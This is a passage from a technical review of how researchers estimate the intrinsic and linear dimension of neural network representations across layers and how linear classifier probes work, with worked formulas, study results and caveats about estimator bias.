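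Noise is the main reason to look further than the second neighbour. Small random errors spread points in every direction, and at very short distances this scatter can hide the underlying surface. Gride, the estimator that Denti and colleagues introduced, addresses this by comparing the distances to two more distant neighbours, numbered n₁ and n₂. Under the same assumptions, their ratio μ has the density

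f(μ) = d (μᵈ − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / [ μ^((n₂ − 1)d + 1) · B(n₂ − n₁, n₁) ],

where B is the beta function, a standard normalising constant. With n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2, this becomes the TwoNN density. For more distant neighbours there is generally no closed formula for d, so a computer searches for the value with the highest likelihood.

Denti and colleagues tested Gride on 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space, with noise added to each coordinate. A single number locates a point on the spiral, so the true dimension is 1.

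| Method | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN, all 5,000 points | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| TwoNN, 5 points | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
| Gride, neighbours 2 and 4 | 3.01 | 2.95 to 3.07 |
| Gride, neighbours 100 and 200 | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
| Gride, neighbours 250 and 500 | 1.560 | 1.557 to 1.562 |
| Gride, neighbours 750 and 1,500 | 0.997 | 0.996 to 0.998 |

Gride estimates the dimension correctly only when each neighbourhood contains almost a third of the data. The last interval is also too narrow, since it excludes the true value. Neighbourhoods this large overlap heavily, but the likelihood treats them as independent.

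Facco and colleagues check for noise by repeating the TwoNN estimate on smaller and smaller random subsets, in which neighbours are further apart, and looking for a range of subset sizes over which the estimate stays level. For 50,000 points from a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions, subsets of about 1,000 points gave a dimension of 2, and larger ones gave higher values because the noise made up more of the distance between neighbours. For 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, the estimate levelled off at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500. However, small subsets give uncertain estimates, as the five-point row in the table shows.

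High dimensions are difficult for all these estimators. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, give the average TwoNN ratio as d/(d − 1), which is 2 in two dimensions but only 1.01 in 101 dimensions. The number of points needed to fill the space evenly also grows exponentially with the dimension, so they recommend treating high estimates as lower bounds.

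### What a gap between the counts can mean

The linear dimension of a flat surface, counting all the variance, equals its intrinsic dimension. A curved surface extends into more linear directions, but locating a point on it takes no more coordinates. A linear dimension far above the intrinsic dimension therefore suggests curvature, though it can have other causes.

Separate clusters can produce the same gap without any curvature. Suppose a layer sorts images of 40 classes into 40 distant clusters, each a flat five-dimensional patch with its own set of directions. The 40 centres can span 39 directions and the patches can add 200 more, for a linear dimension of 239. TwoNN still returns about 5, because every point's nearest neighbours lie in its own patch. Even if all the patches were parallel, the linear dimension could be 44.

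An analyst can reduce this problem by computing both numbers on one class at a time. In the example, the two numbers would then be equal. But real classes may contain their own clusters, such as indoor and outdoor photographs of the same animal.

Estimation error alone can also create a gap between linear and intrinsic dimension. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) reports that TwoNN underestimated the dimension of artificial data whose true dimension was known. A flat cloud of points that varies equally in 200 directions could therefore look curved because TwoNN's estimate was well below 200.

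### The rise and fall in image networks

The founding study of intrinsic dimension across the layers of large networks is *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* by Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019). They applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. For each network, they estimated the dimension at successive layers using 500 images from each of the seven largest categories separately, then averaged the results over the categories.

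The intrinsic dimension rose and then fell with depth, a pattern Ansuini and colleagues call a "hunchback". In the VGG and ResNet networks, it peaked at around 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. The rise was less pronounced in AlexNet. Ansuini and colleagues treat any value above about 20 as a lower bound, so the height of the peak is much less certain than the low values near the output.

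The estimated dimension can rise even though a layer cannot add degrees of freedom. Each representation is a function of the input, so the coordinates that locate the input also locate the representation. But a layer can change the relative size of different variations, and nearest-neighbour estimates are sensitive to this. If images differ greatly in brightness and only slightly in everything else, brightness will dominate the distances and the estimate will be low.

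Ansuini and colleagues tested this explanation on handwritten digits, using a small network whose dimension had shown no initial rise. They added a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for every pixel. The estimated dimension of the inputs fell from about 13 to about 3, even though the images now varied in one more way. A network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy, and its dimension rose and then fell. Early layers seem to shrink large but irrelevant variations, which lets smaller ones affect the distances.

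Where the peak occurs depends on the data. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, used the k-neighbour estimator with k = 20 on six network architectures and eleven datasets. The peak came on average 57% of the way through networks trained on everyday images and digits, but 35% of the way through those trained on medical images. Individual datasets ranged from 5% for prostate scans to 77% for house numbers. The estimated dimension at the peak was roughly twice that of the raw images, and the two had a correlation of 0.89. The layers cannot have doubled the true number of coordinates, so this ratio also depends on what the estimator can detect at each stage.

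### Are the image representations curved?

Ansuini and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18 for activations in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, which has 4,096 units. Explaining 90% of the variance with PCA took about 200 components. They ran PCA on the correlations between units so that units with large activations did not dominate, and they report similar results with raw covariances.

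To check whether TwoNN was merely underestimating the dimension, they generated a Gaussian cloud, which is flat by construction, with the same number of points and the same covariances as the real activations. If TwoNN were merely underestimating, its estimate for this cloud should have been similarly low. It was two orders of magnitude higher, according to the paper, and kept growing as they added points, while the estimate for the real activations was stable.

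This control makes estimator bias an unlikely explanation, but it cannot distinguish curvature from clustering. A single Gaussian cloud has neither, so either could account for the difference. Clustering is a serious possibility in the last hidden layer of a classifier, because the network is trained to separate the classes.

The gap also does not show that training made the representations curved, because a large gap was present before any training. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the PCA count changed with depth in much the same way as in the trained network. The intrinsic dimension stayed low and nearly constant across layers, which the paper attributes to random layers roughly preserving the shape of the input data. Training raised the intrinsic dimension in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer, while the PCA profile changed little.

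### Dimension and generalisation

When Ansuini and colleagues shuffled the labels of the handwritten digits, the small network fitted all its training data, but its intrinsic dimension grew in the second half of the network instead of shrinking. At the output it almost reached the number of units. This agrees with the higher non-negative ranks that Collins and colleagues found in memorising networks.

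Among the 14 ImageNet networks, those with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer were more accurate on new images. The estimated dimension ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Its correlation with top-5 error (the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses) was 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 within the ResNet family.

For this comparison, the researchers used samples of about 2,000 images drawn from all of ImageNet's roughly 1,000 categories, or about two images per category. If a network groups each category tightly, many images will have one very close neighbour from their own category and a much more distant second neighbour from another. The ratio of the second distance to the first will then be large, which lowers the estimated dimension. The more accurate networks may therefore have scored lower partly because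 they form tighter clusters, and not because their representations need fewer coordinates.

The correlation also seems to depend on comparing different architectures. When Ansuini and colleagues trained one VGG-16 design 50 times on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, the correlation between dimension and accuracy was −0.003, so dimension could not identify the most accurate network. They suggest that accuracy varied too little between runs to reveal a relationship.

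### Depth profiles in language models

An image classifier produces one representation per image at each layer, but a language model produces one for every token (a word or part of a word), so the analyst must choose which vectors to treat as data points. Most studies use only the last token of each text. As *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) explains, this token's state can draw on the whole text. The study of mathematics answers mentioned above instead pooled the states from up to 30 successive tokens per answer. A point's nearest neighbours may then be other tokens from the same answer, so the estimate may partly describe how the state changes from one token to the next.

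In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) compared 28 openly available models on multiple-choice questions. They used TwoNN, the k-neighbour estimator and Gride to estimate intrinsic dimension at two places in each transformer block, the output of the MLP (the block's fully connected part) and the residual stream (the running vector to which each block adds its output).

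The dimension of the MLP outputs typically rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell, while the residual stream changed more smoothly. Most estimates lay between 5 and 37, although the vectors had between 768 and 4,096 entries. Other studies find similarly low values. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports TwoNN peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models, even though the vectors in the widest model had almost three times as many entries as those in the narrowest.

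Joshi and colleagues also tested at which layer each model's answer emerged, by converting the residual stream after each layer directly into a prediction. On science and mathematics exam questions, accuracy always rose most sharply after the peak in dimension. They interpret this as compression just before a decision, but stress that the evidence is only correlational. On arithmetic problems, however, the larger Pythia models began to answer correctly just after the residual stream's dimension reached a low point. A peak in dimension therefore does not always mark the layer where the answer emerges.

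The link between dimension and accuracy was also much weaker than in image networks. In the Llama family, a lower dimension in the last layer went with higher accuracy on several datasets, but the strength of this relationship varied greatly. The relationship disappeared when Joshi and colleagues included only models that performed better than the baseline. Adding worked examples to the prompt tended to lower the dimension in the last layer.

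*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) applied TwoNN to the last tokens of passages from Wikipedia. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of all the models, and peaked again near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. Hadfield instead found that dimension decreased through the layers of BERT-base and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Hadfield used a new measure, derived by applying TwoNN to a Gaussian cloud, so the difference could be due to the measure, the models or both.

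Some researchers use the peak as a reference point for other comparisons. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) applied Gride to language models given image captions and found that the layers that best predicted brain activity came after the high-dimensional phase.

### When linear and intrinsic dimension disagree

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues measured linear and intrinsic dimension on the same sentences and found that the two could change in opposite directions. They wrote a template for 17-word sentences with 12 variable positions, such as a nationality, a job, an action and an animal, and chose 50 words for each position. In one version of the dataset, they chose all 12 words independently. In the others, they chose neighbouring words together in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three independent choices. Each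 word was equally common in every version.

They then took the last-token representations from seven Pythia models of different sizes, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The number of linear dimensions needed to explain 99% of the variance grew in proportion to the width of the Pythia models and reached the order of 1,000. The TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens or below. The same held for ordinary text.

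The 99% cutoff probably exaggerates this large gap. The participation ratios show that fewer directions than the intrinsic dimension already held 60–80% of the variance, so much of the growth with width must come from directions along which the data vary only slightly. A wider model has more of these directions available, whether or not it uses them.

Both counts were higher for sentences with more independent choices, but the TwoNN estimate rose by more than the number of choices did. It was about 25 dimensions higher with 12 choices than with 3. The paper notes that sentences are discrete, so they do not strictly form a continuous surface. The estimate is the dimension that such a surface would have if the points had come from one.

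When the researchers shuffled the words within each sentence, the intrinsic dimension fell sharply and the linear count rose. They also compressed each dataset with gzip, a standard file-compression program, and used the compressed size as a measure of superficial variety. Across the eight datasets, four in normal order and four shuffled, this size had a rank correlation of at least 0.86 with the linear count in seven of the nine models. The other two, both small Pythia models, had correlations of 0.47 and −0.50. The correlations between compressed size and intrinsic dimension ranged from −0.36 to 0.05.

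Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues conclude that linear dimension reflects the form of the text and intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning. The timing of changes during training supports the link between intrinsic dimension and meaning. Shuffling began to collapse the intrinsic dimension at around training step 1,000, shortly before the models' scores on language tasks rose quickly. Linear dimension showed no such transition.

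The increase in linear dimension has another possible explanation. In normal order, every sentence ends with one of 50 job titles. After shuffling, any of the roughly 600 words in the vocabulary can come last. If the last-token representations cluster by word, shuffling creates many more clusters, which can raise the linear dimension even if the model represents each word as it did before. Comparing normal and shuffled sentences that end in the same word would remove this difference.

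## How far dimension estimates can be trusted

In both image networks and language models, estimates of intrinsic dimension typically rise over the early layers and fall later. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even for comparing layers.

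### Why the true dimension cannot rise

The proof needs a definition of dimension that does not depend on a sample. Let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the point x. The pointwise dimension at x is

d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r → 0.

On a plane with constant density, this probability is c·r² for some constant c. The ratio is then 2 + log c / log r, which tends to 2 as r shrinks. TwoNN, the k-neighbour estimator and Gride are all meant to estimate this limit, because more data would bring each point's neighbours closer and closer.

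The proof also requires each layer to be Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor. Linear and convolutional layers, ReLU, GELU, softmax, pooling, residual additions and normalisation are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Standard attention is Lipschitz as long as its inputs stay within a bounded region. Operations whose output can jump, such as keeping only the k largest of several values, are not Lipschitz, so for networks that use them the theorem applies only to regions where each layer is Lipschitz.

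Suppose a layer maps x to y. Every point within ρ of x lands within Lρ of y, so the ball of radius Lρ around y holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius ρ around x. Write ν for the distribution of the layer's outputs. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(Lρ), which is negative for small ρ, reverses the inequality:

log ν(B(y, Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L).

As ρ approaches zero, log ρ goes to minus infinity and the constant log L becomes negligible, so d(y) ≤ d(x) for almost every x. Repeating this step for each layer shows that the dimension cannot increase with depth.

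The result also holds for data on several separate surfaces, such as one per class, because the pointwise dimension at x depends only on the data close to x. When Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension of individual ImageNet classes in ResNet-34 and other image networks, the estimates still rose, so mixing the classes cannot fully explain the rise.

They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They took the last-token representations of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts and applied Gride to six pairs of neighbours, from the first and second to the 32nd and 64th. The average of the six estimates rose in all three models, especially in the early layers.

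Strictly applied, the definition gives the representations of a language model dimension zero at every layer. The vocabulary is finite, so one could list all possible prompts, and each prompt that can occur has some positive probability c. Any ball around that prompt's representation, however small, has probability at least c. The ratio in the definition is therefore at most log c / log r, which tends to zero as the radius r shrinks. Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this result to images, because one image can change smoothly into another even though computers store pixels with finite precision.

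### What makes the estimates rise

Schulte and Rügamer attribute the rise to changes in the distances between neighbours. In the early layers of the language models, a point's near and far neighbours moved away from it by similar amounts, which pushed the ratios of their distances towards one. For example, if every point has its two nearest neighbours at distances 1.0 and 1.2, TwoNN estimates a dimension of 1/ln 1.2, or about 5.5. Adding 4 to both distances lowers the ratio to 1.04 and raises the estimate to about 25.5.

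Multiplying both neighbour distances by five would leave the estimate at 5.5. The representations in these models also grow longer with depth, and their average length closely follows the neighbour distances. Uniform growth cannot explain the rise in the estimate, so the expansion must be uneven in some way.

Two other candidates, the number of units and the average cosine similarity between prompts, cannot explain a change between layers. All three models have 4,096 units at every layer, and the average cosine similarity hardly varied with depth, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia.

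The dimension estimates most closely tracked the von Neumann entropy of the PCA spectrum, rising and falling with it in language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which equals ln m when m directions hold equal shares. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the estimates reflect how widely the variance spreads across linear directions.

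But the estimates must also depend on something besides the spectrum. Otherwise, comparing intrinsic with linear dimension would be pointless, since both would measure the same spectrum. Ansuini and colleagues built a Gaussian cloud with the same covariances as their VGG-16 activations, and so the same entropy, yet TwoNN gave the cloud a far higher dimension. Shuffling the words of sentences also moved the linear count and the TwoNN estimate in opposite directions.

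### The distance scale of a sample

Researchers who use these estimators can reply that they measure dimension at a finite distance, not in the limit of zero distance. A finite sample leaves gaps between neighbouring points, and the estimate describes the data at roughly the size of those gaps. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) points out that most estimators set this distance only implicitly, by fixing the number of neighbours.

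A Lipschitz map can change the geometry at a given distance. For example, if 500 points are spread evenly over a strip 1 unit long and 0.0001 wide, a typical point is about 0.001 from its nearest neighbour. That is ten times the width of the strip, so TwoNN gives an estimate close to 1. A linear layer that multiplies the second coordinate by 10,000 turns the strip into a square and raises the estimate to about 2, although the true dimension is 2 both before and after. Detecting the width of the original strip reliably would take hundreds of thousands of points.

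Capelli (2026), in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates*, works out how the TwoNN estimate depends on the number of points N. For smooth d-dimensional data, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as N^(−1/d), and the error of the estimate shrinks in powers of N^(−2/d). Capelli tested this on simulations of a small molecule, describing each configuration by the 45 distances between its ten heavy atoms. These distances have only 24 degrees of freedom. TwoNN estimated a dimension of 7.64 from 100 configurations and 15.57 from 200,000, with no sign of levelling off.

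When d is 24, halving the leading error takes 4,096 times as many points, so collecting more data is rarely practical. Capelli instead fitted the predicted curve to the estimates and extrapolated it, which gave values between 23.5 and 25.3. Ansuini and colleagues treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds, but smaller estimates can also be far too low. The estimate of 7.64 in this example is less than a third of the correct value, 24.

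Specialists widely accept that dimension estimates depend on scale. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2024) explains that noise inflates estimates at short distances and curvature can inflate them at long ones. Its method looks for neighbourhoods within which the density of the data is constant. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) describes proposals to stop seeking the true dimension and instead estimate how many coordinates are sufficient at a chosen neighbourhood size.

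This reply is convincing, and for language models the estimates are informative only when read this way, because the dimension in the strict sense is always zero. But the estimates then have a weaker meaning, and some published claims depend on the stronger one.

### Which claims survive

The rise and fall itself is still a valid description of the geometry. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) applied three estimators to the same activations from four convolutional networks, and all three produced a rise and fall.

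The height of the peak is much less certain. Huang and colleagues' method compares the distances and angles between neighbours with those in simulated balls of each candidate dimension. Their estimates at the peak were between 17 and 37 when they matched both the average and the spread of the angles, but between 115 and 248 when they matched only the spread. On artificial data with a true dimension of 70, in which some points were much further from the centre than others, matching only the spread gave 66.7, while matching both gave 22.8. But the true dimension of the network activations is unknown, so a peak of 100 is not evidence that a layer uses 100 independent features.

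The claim that early layers add degrees of freedom does not hold, but Ansuini and colleagues' explanation of the early rise does, because it concerns the relative size of different variations. Early layers that shrink differences in brightness would raise the estimate in the same way as the layer that widens the strip.

Comparisons at the same layer with the same number of inputs are also more reliable. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) studied five language models and found that the estimated dimension peaked in the early or middle layers, with a much lower peak for shuffled text. During training, the estimates grew and the peak became more pronounced. The theorem applies only to successive layers of one network on one set of inputs, so it does not contradict these differences between texts and between stages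 of training. However, the researchers chose the neighbourhood size for each model, corpus and layer by looking for a level stretch in a plot, which leaves some room for judgement.

Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the point where a model first forms an abstract representation of the text. Part of their evidence does not involve dimension. For example, inputs that were nearest neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer, and probes for grammar and meaning began to perform fairly well around the peak. Their interpretation could therefore be right even if the true dimension never rises. The observed correlations between estimated dimension and accuracy also hold, whatever the estimates measure.

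A gap between linear and intrinsic dimension therefore becomes weaker evidence of curvature. The strip is flat, but it has two linear dimensions if one counts all the variance and an estimated intrinsic dimension of about one. Data with many low-variance directions could show a much larger gap for the same reason.

### Failures on data of known dimension

Tests on artificial data show that dimension estimates can have large errors in either direction. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension. TwoNN and the k-neighbour estimator underestimated the dimension by more as it increased, and using more neighbours did not remove the bias. Placing the same balls in spaces with more coordinates made little difference.

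A ball is an easy case because it extends equally in every direction. *HomID* (2025), a benchmark for dimension estimators, reports that errors on spheres rose sharply when the spheres were squeezed more in some directions than in others. On a set of 24 artificial surfaces without noise, Huang and colleagues found an average error of 11% for TwoNN and 19% for the k-neighbour method. Errors varied a lot between estimates, and 44% of the TwoNN estimates were off by more than 10%.

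Noise can instead make estimates too high. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 points from spheres of dimension 1 to 8, placed in a 32-dimensional space with noise of scale 0.05. The estimates were roughly 2 to 18 times too high, with an estimate of 18.7 for a true dimension of 1. Adly had decided in advance to reject any estimator with an average error above 50% and so drew no conclusions from the dimensions measured in the trained networks.

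The estimate fails because the noise is much larger than the spacing between points. On a circle of radius one, 500 points have an average spacing of about 0.013. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of the 32 coordinates shifts two points relative to each other by about 0.4, roughly thirty times that spacing. The nearest neighbours then depend mostly on the noise, which varies in all 32 directions. A network with fixed weights normally adds no random noise, but small variations that the analyst considers irrelevant affect the estimate in the same way.

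TwoNN also fails when the points are spaced too evenly. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, a one-dimensional curve. The k-neighbour estimator did not recover the correct dimension, and the TwoNN estimate grew without limit as they added points. Every point except the two at the ends has one neighbour on each side at the same distance, so the ratio of its two nearest-neighbour distances is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Only the end points contribute to the sum in the maximum-likelihood formula, each adding about ln 2. For 200 points, the estimate would be 200/(2 ln 2), or about 144.

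Real activations are not this regular, but some training methods are designed to push representations apart. If this spaces them more evenly, it could raise the estimated dimension without adding directions of variation.

Mordacq and colleagues use a different estimator, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points. For n points on a d-dimensional surface, the tree's total length grows as n^((d−1)/d). They measure this length for samples of different sizes, plot its logarithm against ln n, and convert the slope m into a dimension with d = 1/(1 − m). Adding points to a curve barely changes the total length, so m is about 0 and d is about 1. On a plane, m is 1/2 and d is 2.

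This method gave the correct dimension for the helix. Across 33 image models trained without labels, linear classifiers trained on the representations tended to be more accurate when the estimate was lower, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. This correlation makes the estimate useful for ranking models but does not show that the values are correct. The method still relies on finite samples, so it could miss variation smaller than the gaps between points.

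### Sample size and the participation ratio

The participation ratio does not use neighbour distances, but it also depends on the size of the sample. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, consider P inputs and Q units drawn from a much larger population with a true participation ratio of γ. If P, Q and γ are large and the representations have similar lengths, the measured value PR is approximately given by

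1/PR ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ.

If the true dimension is 50, measuring it with 200 inputs and 100 units gives only about 29, because the reciprocal of the measured dimension is 1/200 + 1/100 + 1/50 = 0.035.

The bias comes mainly from the denominator of the ratio, the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This sum equals the average squared dot product between the centred representations of two inputs, taken over all pairs, including each input paired with itself. Self-pairs usually give much larger values than pairs of different inputs. With P inputs, they make up 1/P of the pairs, so they inflate the denominator most in small samples. Pairing each unit with itself has a similar effect when the analyst records only some of the units.

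Chun and colleagues correct this by averaging only over different inputs and different units, in both the numerator and the denominator. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates can be biased. On noisy artificial data with a true value of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 across a wide range of sample sizes.

They also tested the correction on Llama 3, using the last-token representations of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The analyst can record every unit of a language model, so only the correction for inputs made a noticeable difference. With a tenth of the sentences, or about 48 per language, the uncorrected ratio was far too low. It could not have exceeded 47, because 48 centred points span at most 47 directions. It still showed the overall rise and fall across layers, but the corrected ratio revealed finer differences between them.

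A rise in the participation ratio does not conflict with the theorem about Lipschitz maps, because a layer can bend a flat surface into additional linear directions without adding any coordinates. The ReLU in the compass example did this when it raised the rank from 2 to 4.

Chun and colleagues adapted their estimator to curved surfaces by computing it only on points within a small ball and averaging over many balls. They tested it on artificial data formed by passing random inputs through many sine functions and adding noise. The corrected estimate approached the true dimension as they shrank the balls, the smallest of which held four points. TwoNN's estimate was much too high, and the uncorrected local ratio was too low. However, the noise correction requires two recordings of the same inputs with independent noise. Brain recordings can provide these, but a deterministic network gives identical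 activations each time, so the correction cannot remove small variations that the network itself produces.

### Controls to expect

A study that reports an intrinsic dimension should repeat the estimate on smaller subsets of the inputs, as Facco and colleagues did. If the estimate drifts steadily with sample size, as it did for Capelli's molecule, the reported value holds only for the sample size used. If the study's conclusion depends on how the layers rank by dimension, that ranking should stay the same as the sample shrinks. *Prune and distill* (2022) reports a similar check on recordings from rat visual cortex, where four brain areas ranked the same by estimated dimension for every number of neurons tested.

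The study should also include a matched Gaussian cloud like the one Ansuini and colleagues used. If the estimate for this cloud is just as low, neither curvature nor clustering is needed to explain the result. If it is higher, sampling each class from a separate Gaussian with that class's mean and covariances would preserve the clusters and help distinguish curvature from clustering.

Artificial data of known dimension can reveal errors that the matched Gaussian would miss. The artificial data should have the same number of points and units as the real data, a similar imbalance between directions and a plausible level of small-scale variation. Clean, round balls would not have exposed the errors that Adly found. Schulte and Rügamer also propose, as a minimum requirement for new estimators, that estimates should not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This is a fair test of a method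 meant to recover the true dimension. But if a method is meant to describe the data at a finite distance, its estimate should rise whenever a layer widens a narrow strip, and it would then fail the test.

Finally, the analyst should repeat the measurement on the same architecture with random weights. Cheng and colleagues found no peak in untrained language models, which is good evidence that training produces it. In VGG-16, however, the gap between linear and intrinsic dimension was already present before training, so without this control an analyst could wrongly attribute it to learning.

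## Linear probes and what their accuracy shows

Linear probes test how well an affine map can predict a chosen property of the input, such as the class of an image or the part of speech of a word, from a network's activations. Estimates of dimension, by contrast, describe the shape of a set of activations without using any property of the inputs. High probe accuracy is easy to achieve, and it can come from the probe, the training data or the input as well as from what the network has learned.

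### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method to research on image networks. Suppose a network sorts images into D classes, and h is its representation of an image at some layer. The probe computes

softmax(Wh + b),

where W is a matrix with one row per class and b is a vector with one constant per class. The vector Wh + b holds one score per class, and softmax converts the scores z₁, …, z_D into probabilities exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ). The probe predicts the class with the highest probability. With two classes, the boundary between the predictions is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it.

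To train the probe, the analyst runs labelled inputs through the network, stores the activations, and adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct class. The loss on an input is 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The cross-entropy is a convex function of W and b, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

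Training a probe doesn't change the network's weights, because no gradient passes from the probe into the network. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. Probing takes little compute, because the network has to process each input only once and its activations can then be stored. With ResNet-50, an image classifier, they could run about 100 images per second through the network but read the stored activations of 6,000 per second from disk.

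### Why accuracy can rise with depth

Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot add information about the label. The data processing inequality makes this precise. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where the mutual information I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Here X is the label, Y is the representation at one layer and Z is the representation at the next. Probe accuracy can still rise from Y to Z, because a linear probe detects only the information that an affine map can extract.

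For example, suppose a layer has two units, x₁ and x₂, that are each either 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is on. A linear probe on this layer, even with a bias term, can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. Now let the next layer compute h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0). The label equals h₁ − 2h₂, so a linear probe on this layer can classify all four correctly. The second layer contains less information than the first, since it gives the same output for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the label is easier to read from it.

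An affine layer cannot improve the best possible linear fit. Two affine maps in a row are equivalent to one, so a linear probe on the layer's input can compute anything that a linear probe on its output can. Any improvement in the best fit must therefore come from a nonlinearity. Measured accuracy can still rise slightly across an affine layer, because rescaling the features can help a probe that has limited data or stops training early.

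The final step of a neural network classifier is linear, so the classes have to be linearly separable in the last layer. The training loss acts directly only on that layer, and Alain and Bengio point out that separability in the earlier layers is a by-product.

### Results on image networks

In their first experiment, Alain and Bengio used a small network for handwritten digits, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They placed probes before and after every convolution, ReLU and pooling step. Before training, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through the random layers. The first ReLU produced the largest drop, as expected if affine steps cannot lower a linear probe's error. After training, the error fell at almost every step.

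They then probed a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where guessing among the 1,000 categories would give an error of 99.9%.

| Position of the probe | Channels | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Block 1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| Block 3 | 256 | 0.88 |
| Block 7 | 512 | 0.76 |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 0.41 |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

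Part of this trend could come from the number of features each probe had. Alain and Bengio reduced each channel to a single number per image, so probes on deeper layers had more features. A probe on the input would have had only three, so its error of 0.99 does not show how well a linear classifier could do with all the pixels. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 between blocks 8 and 13, which all have 1,024 channels, so the number of features cannot explain the whole trend.

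Probes can also reveal a fault that the training loss doesn't show. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network, too deep to train normally, and added a connection that let the input bypass the first half. The network learned to classify digits, but the probes found no useful signal in the first half, which the network had skipped.

### When any labelling is separable

A probe can also reach perfect accuracy on its training data when the labels are meaningless. Suppose the activation matrix A has n rows, one per example, and q columns, one per feature. If the rows are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ q, the equation Aw = y has a solution w for every list of targets y, including random labels.

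With more examples than features, a formula usually credited to Thomas Cover gives the share of labellings that a linear classifier can fit. Take P points in N dimensions and divide them into two classes in every possible way, which gives 2ᴾ labellings. The number that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

C(P, N) = 2 Σ (P−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to N − 1.

The formula holds for any points in general position, meaning that every subset of N or fewer points is linearly independent. The probe's constant term b acts like an extra feature that always equals 1, so a probe on q features has N = q + 1. Cover applied the result to pattern recognition in 1965, but Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the general proof to Schläfli in the nineteenth century and the two- and three-dimensional cases to Steiner in 1826.

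Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. If some hyperplane that separates the existing points passes through the new one, a tiny shift can put the new point in either class, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is C(P, N − 1). Therefore,

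C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1).

Starting from C(1, N) = 2 and repeating this step leads to the formula.

The four combinations of x₁ and x₂ in the earlier example are the corners of a square. With a constant term, N is 3 and P is 4, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions are the labelling in the example and its reverse.

If P is no larger than N, the sum includes every term and C(P, N) equals 2ᴾ, so every labelling is separable. At P = 2N, exactly half are. The change around this point becomes sharper as the number of features grows:

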